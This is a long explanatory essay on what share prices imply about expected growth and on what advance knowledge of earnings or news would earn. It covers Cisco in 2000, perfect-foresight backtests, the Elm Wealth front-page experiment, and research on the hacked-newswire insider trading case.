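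In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, Pastor and Veronesi (2004) argue that uncertainty about growth lowers the average growth rate needed to justify a share's price. They were responding to the economists Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson, who had argued that internet companies would have to grow implausibly fast to justify their prices. In one example, a share costs 50 times its next dividend and investors require a 20% return. If investors know the dividend's growth rate, it has to be 18% to justify the price. If they are unsure, with a standard deviation of four percentage points, the average has to be only 13.06%. Uncertainty does lower the required average, but the size of the reduction in this example depends on a small chance that growth will stay just under 20% forever, which would make the share almost infinitely valuable.

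### Adding a second number

To get a single answer, an analyst has to estimate one of the unknowns separately. She can take the required return from a model of risk, such as the Capital Asset Pricing Model, and solve for growth. But using such a model requires an estimate of the *equity premium*, the extra return that investors require for holding shares instead of safe bonds, and economists disagree about it. Pastor and Veronesi collected estimates for the years around 2000, including 0.32%, 2%, 3% and 4.8%, and they consider anything from 1% to 5% plausible. If growth is assumed constant, the implied growth of an average share varies by four percentage points across that range.

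The other option is to take the growth forecast as given and solve for the return. The result is the *implied cost of capital*, the discount rate at which published forecasts justify the current price. If analysts forecast fast growth of 16.2% for the $100 share above, its implied cost of capital is 8%. Economists like this measure because it is forward-looking. The usual alternative, averaging past returns, gives only a rough estimate even with decades of data, because returns vary so much.

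But any error in the forecasts ends up in the result. If analysts forecast 16.2% while the investors who set the price expect 12.6%, the method gives 8% when the right answer is 7%. The result therefore depends heavily on whether analysts' forecasts match what investors believe. Analysts' forecasts can be very high. In March 2000, according to Pastor and Veronesi, their forecasts of long-term profit growth for Nasdaq companies averaged 28.8% a year. Few analysts forecast further than about five years ahead, so most of the value comes from the economist's own assumption about what happens afterwards.

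The joint-hypothesis problem applies here too, because a high implied cost of capital may mean either that the company is risky or that its price is too low. An analyst also cannot use the measure to find out what the market expects, because putting the 8% back into the formula returns the analysts' 16.2%.

In a doctoral thesis, *Financial Decision-Making Using the Implied Cost of Capital*, Al Mutairi (2019) compared many published versions of the measure by how well they predicted later returns. Simple versions did better than more complicated ones. One of the best used analysts' price targets to value the distant future, so it was close to asking analysts what return they expected. Replacing analysts' forecasts with statistical ones did not consistently help. Portfolios based on the implied cost of capital also had better returns for their risk than portfolios based on past averages. So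 the measure seems to contain information about future returns, although those returns may have been fair compensation for risk.

### Expectations investing

Alfred Rappaport and Michael Mauboussin turned the reverse calculation into a method for choosing shares. The Expectations Investing website describes three steps.

1. **Estimate what the price implies.** The investor runs a reverse discounted cash flow.
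2. **Look for likely revisions.** She works out whether sales, costs or investment has the greatest effect on the share's value. She then studies the company's competitors and past results to judge whether other investors will have to raise or lower their expectations.
3. **Buy, sell or hold.** She weighs the possible outcomes to get an expected value, and buys only if the price is far enough below it to leave a margin of safety after tax.

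The size of the excess return depends on how large the discount is and how quickly it closes. Suppose a share costs $80, is worth $100 and pays no dividends, and investors require 8% a year. If the price catches up with the value in one year, the buyer earns 35%. If it takes five years, she earns about 13% a year, and if it takes ten years, about 10.4%.

The identification problem affects this method too, because the calculation needs a required return. An investor who assumes 8% when everyone else requires 7% will think the market expects too much from almost every company. She can partly avoid this by comparing companies of similar risk, because the same mistake affects all of them. If one of two similar companies needs growth of 16% to justify its price and the other needs 9%, she can still infer that the market expects more growth from the first, even if both numbers are too high.

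Rappaport and Mauboussin say that their method improves an investor's odds of earning superior returns. As evidence, the website cites research finding that prices respond to changes in a company's cash-flow prospects and reflect those prospects far into the future. This research supports using prices to estimate expectations, but it also suggests that those expectations are hard to improve on. CFA Institute's *Book Review* (2022) of the revised edition praises the framework and explains each step but does not report a test of its returns.

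An independent test would be hard to design because the method does not specify which shares to buy. Two investors can infer the same forecast from a price and disagree about how it will change. Al Mutairi's portfolios test a related idea, buying shares that are cheap relative to published forecasts, but involve no judgment about whether those forecasts will change.

### Cisco in March 2000

Cisco Systems makes the equipment that carries internet traffic, and investors in the late 1990s correctly expected that traffic to grow enormously. On March 27, 2000, its shares reached $82 and it became the world's most valuable company, worth $569 billion, according to Cisco's *Market capitalization*. The shares closed that day at $80.06, about 222 times the $0.36 per share that Cisco earned in the fiscal year that ended that July.

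Suppose, generously, that Cisco could have paid out all its profits (it was paying no dividends), and that after ten fast years its growth would have slowed to 6%, the figure Bernstein uses for the average company. For investors to earn a 10% return at this price, profits had to grow by about 34% a year and reach about $49 billion in fiscal 2010. For an 8% return, profits had to grow by about 23% a year and reach about $22 billion. But US government bonds yielded more than 6% at the time, so 8% would have been a small reward for the risk. Using Cisco's own adjusted profit, which leaves out most of the cost of its acquisitions, lowers the 34% to about 28%.

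Applied Finance Group did similar sums in *Value Expectations™ Cisco Systems* (2000), using the August share price of $66. To justify that price at its existing profit margin, Cisco had to increase its sales by 65% a year for five years, taking them past $140 billion in 2004. If sales grew by only 50% a year, its margin before interest, tax and depreciation had to rise from 32% to an average of 43%. The firm would not bet against Cisco meeting its targets, but it saw little room for the shares to rise even if it did. It also said that Cisco had been cheap at the end of 1994, when its shares cost more than 50 times profit, because the performance needed to justify that price was far below what Cisco went on to achieve. The firm made this judgement in hindsight, using a tool it was selling.

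In *Cisco's Formidable Challenge*, the money manager Tilson (2000) worked forwards from scenarios instead. He started from a share price of about $57 that October and assumed that Cisco would match analysts' forecasts for two years, then grow by 30% a year for three more. If investors then valued Cisco as highly as General Electric, one of the most admired companies of the time, its shareholders would earn 9% a year. They would earn 23% a year only if investors still paid 75 times profit after those five years. Tilson gave this outcome a 40% chance, which he called "wildly optimistic", but his probability-weighted average return was still less than 12% a year.

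The growth that followed was good by ordinary standards. The table below uses figures from Cisco's *Selected Financial Data* (2001) and *2004 Annual Report to Shareholders* (2004), and from the results Cisco (2026) announced in August.

| Fiscal year | 2000 | 2004 | 2026 | Yearly growth, 2000–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $18.9 billion | $22.0 billion | $63.3 billion | 4.8% |
| Net profit | $2.7 billion | $4.4 billion | $13.3 billion | 6.4% |
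| Profit per share | $0.36 | $0.62 | $3.33 | 8.9% |

Cisco's sales in 2004 were less than a sixth of the $140 billion that Applied Finance Group had calculated. Even if investors required a return of only 8%, the March 2000 price implied a profit of $22 billion by 2010, and Cisco's profit was still well below that in 2026. Profit per share grew faster than total profit because Cisco bought back a large part of its shares.

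An investor who bought Cisco shares in March 2000, expecting its sales to more than triple and its profits to grow fivefold, was right about the company but saw the shares fall below $9 in 2002. Mould (2025), in *Is 2025 more bubbly than 1999?*, concludes that Cisco delivered the substantial long-term growth people expected, and that a short-term slump caused the trouble. The slump mattered, as Cisco lost $1 billion in fiscal 2001. But the share price in March 2000 required sales to far more than triple over a quarter of a century, so long-term growth also fell short.

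Even this doesn't quite prove that the price was irrational. Pastor and Veronesi found that they could justify Cisco's value of $456 billion on March 10. They assumed an equity premium of 3%, and that for about 15 years Cisco would earn four percentage points more on its shareholders' capital each year than older companies did. The assumption about returns was not absurd, since Cisco had averaged 47% a year in the 1990s, against 13% for the older companies. Uncertainty about the size of Cisco's advantage accounted for the rest of the price. On this view, the price was an average over many possible futures, including a few spectacular ones, and Cisco's actual results fell among the poor ones.

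They set the amount of uncertainty in their model to fit the price, so they use volatility as a separate check that the amount is reasonable. With that much uncertainty, Cisco's shares should have swung by about 60% a year, and the actual figure was between 52% and 70%. But shares also swing wildly when enthusiasm drives the price, so this check can't distinguish their explanation from a bubble. They claim only that a rational explanation is possible, which seems fair.

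Cisco's shares closed above their 2000 record on December 10, 2025, at $80.25, according to CNBC's *Cisco's stock closes at record for first time since dot-com peak* (2025). In Bloomberg's *Cisco Shares Finally Top Dot-Com Record After More Than 25 Years*, Vlastelica and Reinicke (2025) attribute the recovery largely to spending on artificial intelligence. Someone who bought at the peak had waited more than 25 years and gained only the dividends Cisco paid in the later part of that time. The company was still worth about $250 billion less than in 2000 because it had far fewer shares, according to Sherwood News' *After a quarter century Cisco surpasses dot com bubble closing high*.

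In May 2026 Cisco's shares rose more than 13% in a day after strong results and reached $119.36 (Estrada, 2026, *Critical infrastructure for the AI era*). That November Cisco reported a record quarter and raised its forecast of AI-related sales to $9 billion. The shares fell 5%, to $96.54 (Moadel, 2026, *Cisco Slides 5% Despite Raising AI Outlook to $9 Billion*), and analysts at Citi suggested that growth might have peaked.

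## Simulations: what perfect knowledge of future earnings would have earned

Buyers of Cisco shares in March 2000 expected far more profit than the company went on to make. An investor who knew the true figures would have stayed away, and researchers have worked out what this kind of knowledge would have earned across thousands of companies. They pick a past date, form a portfolio as if an investor had already known the profits that companies reported later, and measure its return. Using later information is usually a mistake in a *backtest* (a simulation of how a trading rule would have done on past data), and economists call it *look-ahead bias*. Researchers do it deliberately here to find out what a forecast would earn if it were perfect and nobody else had it.

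High returns in these simulations are not evidence against market efficiency. Next year's profit is not public information, so a price that reflects all public information should still move as the profit becomes known. Foresight would earn nothing only if investors had already predicted every profit or if profits had no effect on share prices.

### Ball and Brown's portfolios, 1957 to 1965

In the 1960s many accounting theorists thought reported profit was close to meaningless because it combines items that accountants measure in incompatible ways. Ball and Brown (1968), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Accounting Income Numbers*, used share prices to test this view, reasoning that investors would ignore a meaningless number.

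Companies' profits tend to rise and fall together, so to measure unexpected profit, they first estimated how each company's profit had changed in past years when the average profit of the others changed. They used this relationship and the average change in the current year to predict the company's change. They counted a larger change than predicted as good news and a smaller one as bad news. They also tried simply predicting that this year's profit would equal last year's. They removed market-wide movements from share returns in a similar way, leaving only the part specific to each company.

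The sample covered 261 New York Stock Exchange companies over the fiscal years 1957 to 1965, or 2,340 firm-years (a firm-year is one company's results for one year). Ball and Brown calculated what $1 would have become if spread over all the good-news shares a year before the annual profit announcement, and did the same for the bad-news shares. The table shows their results for earnings per share, after removing market movements.

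| End of month | Good news | Bad news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months before the announcement | $1.000 | $1.000 | $0.000 |
| 6 months before | $1.034 | $0.948 | $0.086 |
| 1 month before | $1.062 | $0.912 | $0.150 |
| Month of the announcement | $1.073 | $0.905 | $0.168 |
| 2 months after | $1.078 | $0.897 | $0.181 |

Profits clearly mattered to investors, but they learned little from the announcement. Ball and Brown concluded that about 85 to 90% of the annual report's content had reached prices before it appeared, perhaps through quarterly reports. Buying the good-news shares and selling the bad-news shares short a year before the announcement would have earned about 8% on each dollar traded, while doing so a month before would have earned about 0.9%. The gap between the two groups' returns kept widening a little after the announcement, a drift that later became a research subject,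 but Ball and Brown estimated that trading costs above about 1% would have used up the profit.

Over the year before the announcement, the average share moved 16.5% up or down relative to what the market's movements would predict. An investor who knew the direction for every share could have earned all of that, while one who knew only the direction of the profit news could have earned about half. The other half came from things that this year's profit doesn't measure, which would include news about later years and changes in the required return.

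The textbook chapter *Ball and Brown (1968)* describes a simulated investor who knows whether each company's profit will beat expectations but not by how much, and who must put the same amount into every share. She might have done better if she had known the size of the surprises or could have chosen how much to invest in each share.

A bigger limitation is that Ball and Brown measured surprises against a simple rule, while investors may have known much more. Their test counted a doubling of profit as good news even if everyone expected it. *Expectations and Share Prices* compares the returns investors would have earned from different kinds of knowledge. Knowing analysts' consensus earnings forecast would have earned no excess return. Knowing the actual earnings would have earned one, and knowing which companies' earnings analysts had most underestimated would have earned much more. The largest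 returns would have come from knowing which forecasts analysts were about to revise the most. We would expect this order if a share's return depends on how expectations change.

### Fifty years later, in 17 countries

*Ball and Brown (1968) After Five Decades* (Ball and Brown, 2019) repeats the test with daily prices and more than 110,000 American firm-years. Good news means that earnings per share rose, and bad news means that they fell. The American data run from 1971 to 2017, and the data for 16 other countries start in 1989. The table shows how much more the good-news shares returned than the bad-news shares in the United States and eight of the other countries. The last column is calculated from the other three.

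| Country | 360 days before the announcement | Announcement day | Next 180 days | Part of the total that came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27.9% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 89% |
| United Kingdom | 26.6% | 1.1% | 3.3% | 86% |
| Germany | 22.0% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 90% |
| Japan | 15.0% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 90% |
| South Korea | 19.7% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 92% |
| China | 19.4% | 0.5% | 3.4% | 83% |
| Hong Kong | 20.0% | 1.9% | 3.9% | 78% |
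| Malaysia | 14.1% | 0.8% | 2.9% | 79% |
| Indonesia | 20.4% | 0.4% | 6.8% | 74% |

In all 17 countries, most of the gap opened before the announcement, and the pre-announcement gap was statistically significant in each. The gap on the day itself never reached 2%. The drift afterwards was positive everywhere, significant in 15 of the 16 other countries, and generally larger in smaller markets. *A Replication Study of Ball and Brown (1968)* (2014) found that Chinese share prices reacted notably less to bad profit news than American ones did.

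The American gap before the announcement is much wider than in the original study, where the same simple rule gave about 17%. The original sample probably explains part of the difference, because it included only companies with an unbroken record of profits from 1946 to 1966, which left out young companies and those that had failed. Ball and Brown list this among the weaknesses of their 1968 paper, along with its crude up-or-down measure of news. They write that the design "would not pass muster today", though the main result has held up.

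Knowing the size of a change in earnings helps more when earnings fall than when they rise. Kothari, Schonberger and colleagues, in *The First Half-Century of Empirical Capital Markets Research in Accounting in Pictures*, sorted companies into 25 groups by the change in earnings per share, relative to the share price, for fiscal years from 1972 to 2022. In the year up to the announcement, the group with the steepest falls returned 47% less than other companies of similar size. The group with the second-largest increases returned 12% more, but the group with the largest increases returned 5% less. This may be because the change is divided by the share price at the end of the year, so even a modest recovery in profit looks enormous if the shares have collapsed.

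The value of foresight also depends on how researchers adjust returns for risk. Lan, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Pre-PEAD*, gave an imaginary investor "god-like" knowledge of the coming year's profit news, using American data from 1974 to 2024. After adjustment for the market, company size, value and momentum, buying the half of shares with the better news and selling the other half short earned 6.4% over the year before the announcement. Doing the same with the best and worst fifths earned 9.2%. Both figures are far below the 28% in Ball and Brown's newer data, but the sample and the definition of a surprise also differ, so one can't attribute the whole gap to risk.

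They then replaced the foresight with public information. At the start of each year they scored shares on measures that earlier research had linked to later returns, such as asset growth. Portfolios formed on these scores earned roughly 40 to 60% as much as the portfolios with perfect foresight. This follows earlier work by Ou and Penman, who predicted profits from published accounts.

The scores were not very good at predicting profits, though. Among the fifth of shares that looked cheapest, about 57% later had better profit news than the median company. A method that is right 57% of the time should earn about a seventh as much from profit news as perfect foresight would, assuming that its hits and misses are of similar size. The scores earned several times that, so they probably reflected something besides next year's profit, which may be mispricing or a risk that the four adjustments miss.

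### Forty per cent a year

Ball and Brown's investor ignored share prices when choosing what to buy. *Uncertainty-Aware Lookahead Factor Models for Quantitative Investing* (Chauhan, Alberg and Lipton, 2020) simulates an investor who compares next year's profit with today's price, which is closer to what a professional would do. The measure is operating profit (earnings before interest and taxes) divided by *enterprise value*, which is the value of a company's shares plus its debts, minus its cash.

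Suppose two companies each make an operating profit of $100 million. Company A has an enterprise value of $1 billion and will make $150 million next year. Company B has an enterprise value of $5 billion and will make $300 million. An investor who knew this would buy A, because next year's profit will be 15% of A's enterprise value but only 6% of B's, even though B's profit will triple.

Chauhan and colleagues simulated investing in American companies outside the financial sector, leaving out the smallest. Each month from 2000 to 2019, the simulation ranked the shares and put equal amounts into the top 50. Ranking by actual operating profit over the next 12 months returned 40% a year. Ranking by current operating profit returned 14.0%, while the S&P 500 returned 6.05%. Over 20 years, these rates would turn $1,000 into about $837,000, $13,700 and $3,200, respectively.

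Returns rose steadily as the investor saw further ahead. Euclidean's *What Matters Is What Is Yet To Come* (2019), a letter from the investment firm where Chauhan and Alberg worked, extended the foresight to four years and found the same pattern. Its simulation had to stop in 2014 because four years' foresight requires four more years of data. With one year's foresight, knowing free cash flow (the cash left after a company has paid for its investments) and knowing operating profit each earned about 40% a year. Over longer horizons, operating profit seemed more valuable. Euclidean's *Systematic Investing and Deep Learning*, which runs to 2019, also ranks operating profit first, with free cash flow a close second.

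This pattern fits Ball and Brown's finding that knowing the annual profit a month early was worth little. Investors collectively have a good idea of what a company will report next month but know much less about what it will earn in three years, so there is more to gain from knowing the distant figure.

### What real forecasts captured

Forecasts also get less accurate at longer horizons. When Chauhan and colleagues replaced the true profits with forecasts, returns rose as the horizon lengthened to 12 months, then fell at longer horizons.

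Their forecasts came from neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. The researchers trained the networks on company accounts from 1970 to 1999 and tested them on 2000 to 2019. For each company, a network used five years of figures, recent share price movements and a few other facts, such as the industry, to predict the next year's accounts. The error in the table is the average squared error on a standardised scale, so lower is better. Ranking companies on current profit is the same as forecasting that nothing will change.

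| Profit used in the ranking | Forecast error | Yearly return, 2000–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Current profit | 0.65 | 14.0% |
| Forecast from a simple linear model | 0.52 | 15.5% |
| Forecast from a neural network | 0.48 | 16.2% |
| The same type of network, allowing for uncertainty | 0.48 | 17.7% |
| Next year's true profit | 0 | 40% |

The basic network removed about a quarter of the forecast error but earned only 2.2 of the 26 extra percentage points a year that perfect foresight earned. One would expect such a small share if investors had already priced in most of what anyone could predict from past accounts.

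The best result, 17.7% a year, came from a version in which the network also estimated how uncertain each forecast was. The ranking then marked down companies whose profits were hard to predict. This added 1.5 points a year without making the forecasts more accurate. It also made returns steadier, and the Sharpe ratio (the return above a safe investment, divided by the volatility) rose from 0.68 to 0.84. Ranking companies on current profit gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.52.

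The case for neural networks in particular is weak. Their Sharpe ratio was not significantly higher than the linear model's, except in the versions that allowed for uncertainty. Chauhan and colleagues also divided all the shares into ten groups by rank. The top tenth returned 1.38% a month using the basic network's forecasts and 1.39% using current profit, so the forecasts did not help pick the best shares. They did help identify the worst, as the bottom tenth returned 0.57% a month using the network's forecasts and 0.73% using current profit.

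Some evidence suggests that accuracy itself mattered. The researchers saved a network after each round of training, and as its errors fell, the simulated returns rose. But the simulations all covered the same 20 years, so they are closer to one test than to many. The chart supporting the 12-month horizon also covers 2000 to 2019. If the researchers used it to choose the horizon, hindsight contributed a little to the 17.7%.

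An earlier version, *Improving Factor-Based Quantitative Investing by Forecasting Company Fundamentals* (Alberg and Lipton, 2017), covered 2000 to 2016 and had similar results. Ranking shares on profit would have earned 44% a year with perfect foresight, 17.1% with the best forecasts and 14.4% with current profit. The paper also tested a network that predicted share returns directly, which earned 11.3%, less than ranking on current profit. Returns are much noisier than profits, and the network learned patterns in the old data that did not last.

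### What the 40% includes

Euclidean concludes in its letter that the perfect-foresight results show its forecasts still have much room for improvement. That may be true, but the 40% is a poor guide to how much, because the simulations measure what an investor would earn by knowing the outcome, not by having the best possible forecast of it. In the earlier example of a $100 share that will pay either $120 or $80, the best possible forecast earned only the required 4%. Someone who knows which payment will arrive earns 20% whenever it is $120, and can avoid the share or sell it short whenever it is $80.

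A company's profit next year depends partly on events nobody can foresee, such as a factory fire or a lawsuit. An investor who had known 2008's profits at the start of that year would have known a good deal about the financial crisis. Even the best possible forecast from the information available at the time would have been wrong to some degree, and nobody knows by how much. The network's error of 0.48 could be close to the smallest possible error or well above it.

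The simulations also make trading easier than it would have been. Chauhan and colleagues charged each trade one cent a share, plus a penalty that reached 1% of the price when the trade equalled a tenth of the share's monthly volume, the most they allowed. The simulated returns closely matched those of a real portfolio that followed a similar strategy from 2009 to 2018, but that portfolio's managers did not know the future. If a fund always bought just before good news, other traders would notice and buy too, and prices would rise before the fund had finished buying. The simulation charges the fund the penalty but keeps market prices at their historical levels.

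The portfolio's size is another problem. In the 2017 version, the portfolio was always worth about $100 million, adjusted for the level of the stock market. A real fund that started with $100 million and earned 40% a year for 20 years would have about $84 billion, far too much to invest in 50 companies when some are worth only a few hundred million dollars. The 40% is therefore a return on a modest sum, and nobody could have compounded it for two decades.

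Ranking companies on current profit relative to price, which takes no foresight, already beat the S&P 500 by about 8 points a year, so foresight added 26 of the 34 points. The simulated investor also takes the share price into account, unlike the time traveller who chose IBM over Standard Oil in 1950, so the ranking excludes companies whose growth is already reflected in their price. Ball and Brown's investor did make money without looking at prices, but she was trading on changes in a single year's profit, which are harder to anticipate than IBM's long rise.

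Foresight may not improve every measure used to rank shares. In a similar simulation on car-industry shares, Sorsky found that many measures did far better when calculated from future accounts, but those that worked best on current accounts generally gained nothing from foresight. The simulation covered only one industry, and with so few companies, chance could have strongly influenced which measures did best.

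*Even God Would Get Fired as an Active Investor* (Gray, 2021) simulated a manager who knew in advance how shares would perform, so she didn't need to infer it from profits. She earned great returns but also suffered "gut-wrenching drawdowns", or large falls from earlier peaks. As in Shleifer and Vishny's argument, her clients might have withdrawn their money before prices recovered.

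## Experiments: traders who saw the news before the market did

The investors in these simulations followed fixed rules, such as putting equal amounts into the 50 best-ranked shares. Real people who get the news early must judge how prices will respond and how much to bet. Researchers have studied people doing this in a game with small prizes and in one of the largest securities frauds in American history.

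### Tomorrow's front page

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, conjectured that an investor who got the news 24 hours early would go bust within a year. Haghani, White and Bell (2024), in *When a Crystal Ball Isn’t Enough to Make You Rich*, describe an experiment on this idea that their investment firm, Elm Wealth, ran in November 2023.

Researchers gave $50 each to 118 young adults, nearly all graduate students of finance or business at selective American universities. The game covered 15 days, one from each year between 2008 and 2022. For each day, players saw the front page of the Wall Street Journal in advance, with market prices blacked out. They could bet on or against the S&P 500 and 30-year US government bonds, or skip the day. If the paper was Wednesday's, which covered Tuesday's news, they traded at Monday's closing prices and the game closed their positions at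 Tuesday's closing prices. A third of the days had employment reports and a third had announcements from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Players could use *leverage*, which means betting more money than they had, up to 50 times their own in each market. They kept whatever they had at the end, up to $100.

The players made 2,067 trades and got the direction right 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance. They were right on 56.2% of their bond trades but only 48.2% of their stock trades, and they traded stocks more often. The average player gained 3.2%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. About 45% lost money, 16% went bust, and 20% reached the $100 limit.

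The front pages may even have contained hints about prices. Journalists often describe news based on how markets reacted, for instance by calling a jobs report "weak" because bonds rallied after it. However, all 118 players were betting on the same 30 price movements, so the 2,067 trades are less evidence than they seem, and a different set of 15 days might have given a noticeably different success rate.

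### How much to bet

Someone who is usually right can still lose almost everything by betting too much. Suppose the stock market moves 1.75% a day, up or down, and a trader predicts its direction correctly on 55 of 100 days. The table shows what happens to $1,000 over those 100 days if she uses the same leverage every day.

| Leverage | Gain or loss each day | Final value of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
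| 3 times | 5.25% | $1,473 |
| 6 times | 10.5% | $1,648 |
| 13 times | 22.75% | $711 |
| 20 times | 35% | $56 |

She loses money at high leverage because recovering from a loss takes a larger percentage gain. After losing 35%, she needs to gain 54% to recover. The *Kelly criterion*, a formula from 1956, gives the bet size that makes money grow fastest in the long run. When gains and losses are the same size, that bet is a fraction 2p − 1 of the trader's money, where p is the probability that she is right. If she is right 55% of the time, the bet is 10% of her money, or about 6 times leverage on a 1.75% move.

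The players' leverage averaged 13 times on stocks and 10 times on bonds, and it exceeded 20 times on about 30% of the days they traded. As a group, they were right by two to one on eight of the 30 trading opportunities, but they didn't bet more heavily on those.

Haghani and colleagues calculated what the players would have earned if they had kept their predictions but always used 6 times leverage on stocks and 8 times on bonds. They also tested a simple rule for direction, buying stocks and betting against bonds when most of the news pointed to a stronger economy, with similar rules for inflation, energy prices and the Federal Reserve. They then invited five successful traders to play, including the head of trading at a large American bank and the founder of a large hedge fund.

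| | Direction right | Average gain | Went bust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 players | 51.5% | 3.2% | 16% |
| Same predictions, fixed leverage | 51.5% | 10% | 0% |
| Simple rule, fixed leverage | 58% on stocks, 64% on bonds | 140% | no |
| Five veteran traders | 63% | 130% | 0% |

Haghani and colleagues attribute the veterans' success mostly to better bet sizes. The veterans skipped about a third of the opportunities and bet heavily on a few. But judging by the table, predicting the direction of prices seems to have mattered at least as much for the average gain, and bet size mainly for survival. Sensible leverage alone would have raised the players' gain only to 10%, while the simple rule at the same leverage made 140%. The comparison isn't exact. The players' payouts were capped at double their stake, and the rule may have benefited from hindsight because it came from an analysis of the same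 15 days. Betting more on the best opportunities is also partly a matter of prediction, since a trader has to know which of her predictions are good.

The veterans' results are encouraging but weak evidence. Haghani and colleagues chose five people for their past success, and those five played unsupervised and made roughly 100 trades in total. Their median gain was 60%, below the average, which one or two very good scores pulled up. The students may also be less reckless when they invest for real, because in the experiment they risked a free $50 rather than their savings.

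The experiment also tested only economic news and whole markets. Haghani and colleagues say that players might have done much better with advance news about individual companies, as the traders in the fraud had.

### The stolen press releases

Companies usually send earnings announcements to a newswire, a firm that distributes press releases, several hours before publication. Between 2010 and 2015, hackers broke into the three largest newswires and sold the unpublished releases to traders, sometimes for a share of the profits. The American securities regulator, the SEC (2015), charged 32 defendants and put the profits at more than $100 million. In one case the traders had only 36 minutes between the company sending its release and the newswire publishing it, and they made $511,000.

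The traders needed to know more than whether profits had risen, because that alone would have led them to buy some shares that were about to fall. In a later complaint, the SEC (2016) describes an April 2013 release from Edwards Lifesciences, a maker of heart valves. Earnings per share had more than doubled, but the company was lowering its forecast for the next quarter. Traders began selling the shares short within an hour of the upload, and after publication the price fell from $82.81 to $64.60. A week later they shorted shares of the software company SolarWinds, whose earnings had risen from 23 cents a share to 30. Analysts had expected 39 cents, and the price fell by more than $7.

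Akey, Grégoire and Martineau (2022), in *Price revelation from insider trading*, treated the fraud as a natural experiment. A company typically uses only one newswire, and the hackers kept losing and regaining access to the newswires. They could therefore read only some companies' results at any given time, and a company's announcement might be exposed in one quarter and safe in another. The researchers compared exposed and unexposed announcements in a sample of about 44,000. Their lecture slides on the study, *Price Revelation from Insider Trades* (2026), report that a company's size, number of analysts and earnings surprises were about the same in exposed and unexposed periods. Differences in price behaviour were therefore probably due to the stolen news.

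They also identified 724 announcements that the traders had traded on. These tended to come from larger companies that more analysts followed and whose shares were cheaper to trade. The traders also preferred releases in which the numbers and the wording pointed the same way. But prosecutors may have picked the cases that were easiest to prove, so the 724 may not be typical of everything the traders did.

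*The signal quality of earnings announcements* (Xie, 2020) studied how well the same traders chose their trades. The main figures are in *Knowing the Future Isn't That Helpful* (Levine, 2019), a column about Xie's research. The traders used only 9.25% of the releases they had. They were 40% likelier to trade when profit and revenue had both beaten expectations or both missed them, and less likely to trade when analysts disagreed about what to expect. Even so, the SEC put their success rate at 77%. The shares they chose moved by 5.15% on average, compared with 11.3% for the tenth of shares that rose the most and the tenth that fell the most. Only 31% of their trades were in those two groups, compared with 20% if they had chosen at random.

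### How little a surprise explains

A trader who knows an earnings surprise in advance still can't predict most of the price movement. Akey and colleagues compared earnings surprises with overnight returns, measured from the market's close to its opening the next morning. They defined the surprise as reported earnings per share minus analysts' consensus forecast, divided by the share price. A surprise worth 1% of the share price moved an unexposed share by about 1.4% on average, but surprises explained only about 6% of the variation in overnight returns.

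The researchers also used machine learning to score how favourable the wording of each release was. The wording alone explained about as much as the earnings surprise did, and the two together explained 11 to 12%. Wu, Akin and colleagues (2025), a team that includes Grégoire and Martineau, studied more than 138,000 press releases from 2005 to 2023 and also found that the text was about as informative as the earnings surprise.

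Even information this weak can be profitable if a trader chooses which releases to trade on. If predictions and returns both follow bell curves, an investor whose information explains 11.5% of the variation will get the direction right about 61% of the time if she trades on every release. If she trades only on the 9.25% with the strongest signals, she will be right about 77% of the time, and about 29% of her trades will be in the two groups that moved the most. The actual traders were right 77% of the time, and 31% of their trades were in those two groups. This match is closer than one should expect from such a rough calculation, especially as the traders also chose shares that were easy to trade. Still, it suggests that they needed no special insight to do this well, and that they profited largely by ignoring nine releases out of ten.

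Some of the remaining 88% might be predictable. The researchers' regressions fit straight lines, reduce the text to a single score and measure surprises against the consensus forecast, which may differ from what investors expected. An expert who read the whole release might do better. The SEC explained the traders' failures by saying that a release can mix good and bad news or match what analysts already expected, and that investors may focus on only one part of it.

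### Why the exposed shares reacted less

When the news became public, the prices of exposed shares responded about 15% less to a given surprise than the prices of unexposed shares. In *Price Revelation from Insider Trading*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Akey and colleagues explain that the prices had already moved that afternoon, while the traders were buying and selling. By the next day's close, the total response was the same for both groups.

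Suppose good news will raise a share from $100 to $110. If nobody has seen the news early, the whole $10 rise comes after the announcement. If traders with the stolen release have already pushed the price up to $101.50, only $8.50 of the rise is left, a reduction of 15%. That 15% is an average over all the exposed announcements, including many that the traders probably ignored. In cases the SEC reported, the reduction was as high as 50%.

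Dealers also noticed something unusual and widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, which made trading more expensive for everyone, including the people with the stolen news. An earlier draft of the study, *Price Revelation from Insider Trading* (2019), includes evidence that professional traders followed the unusual buying and selling, which would have moved prices further. This resembles Grossman and Stiglitz's model, in which informed traders reveal part of what they know by trading on it. But most of the response still came after publication, so prices did not fully reflect the private information, as they would have to under the strong form of market efficiency.

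### Comparing the students and the fraudsters

The stolen news was clearly valuable, and court evidence allows a rough comparison with what one group of defendants earned without it. Judge Madeline Cox Arleo's 2015 opinion in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Dubovoy et al* describes the trading of several funds run from Moscow, which denied using stolen releases. According to the SEC's expert, the funds made about $8 million between October 2012 and August 2015 on trades that fitted the scheme, and lost $4 million on their other trades. That loss excludes a single position in Intercept Pharmaceuticals, which made about $22 million, more than all the suspicious trades combined. The defence's expert said that many of the suspicious trades had lost money, but the judge gave little weight to his analysis of the profits.

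The fraudsters had several advantages over Elm Wealth's students. They knew what each company was about to report, and they could roughly judge investors' expectations from analysts' published forecasts. A newspaper's front page doesn't always include those expectations, and several students said it would have been more useful if they had known what the market was worried about at the time. The fraudsters could also choose among thousands of releases, while the students had 15 days. According to Levine, the fraudsters traded more aggressively on the announcements that went on to move prices more, whereas the students' bets were no larger when they were right.

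Even with a 77% success rate, the fraudsters would have risked losing everything if they had made bets as large as some of the students did. At 20 times leverage, a 5.15% move in the wrong direction wipes out a trader's entire stake. Someone who is right 77% of the time will more likely than not be wrong at least once in her first three trades.

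## Surveys: analysts' growth forecasts and the returns that followed

The traders with the stolen press releases used analysts' published forecasts to help judge what investors expected. Economists can use such forecasts to study expectations over much longer periods. The records go back to the 1970s, so researchers can compare what analysts predicted for thousands of companies with what those companies later earned, and with the returns on their shares.

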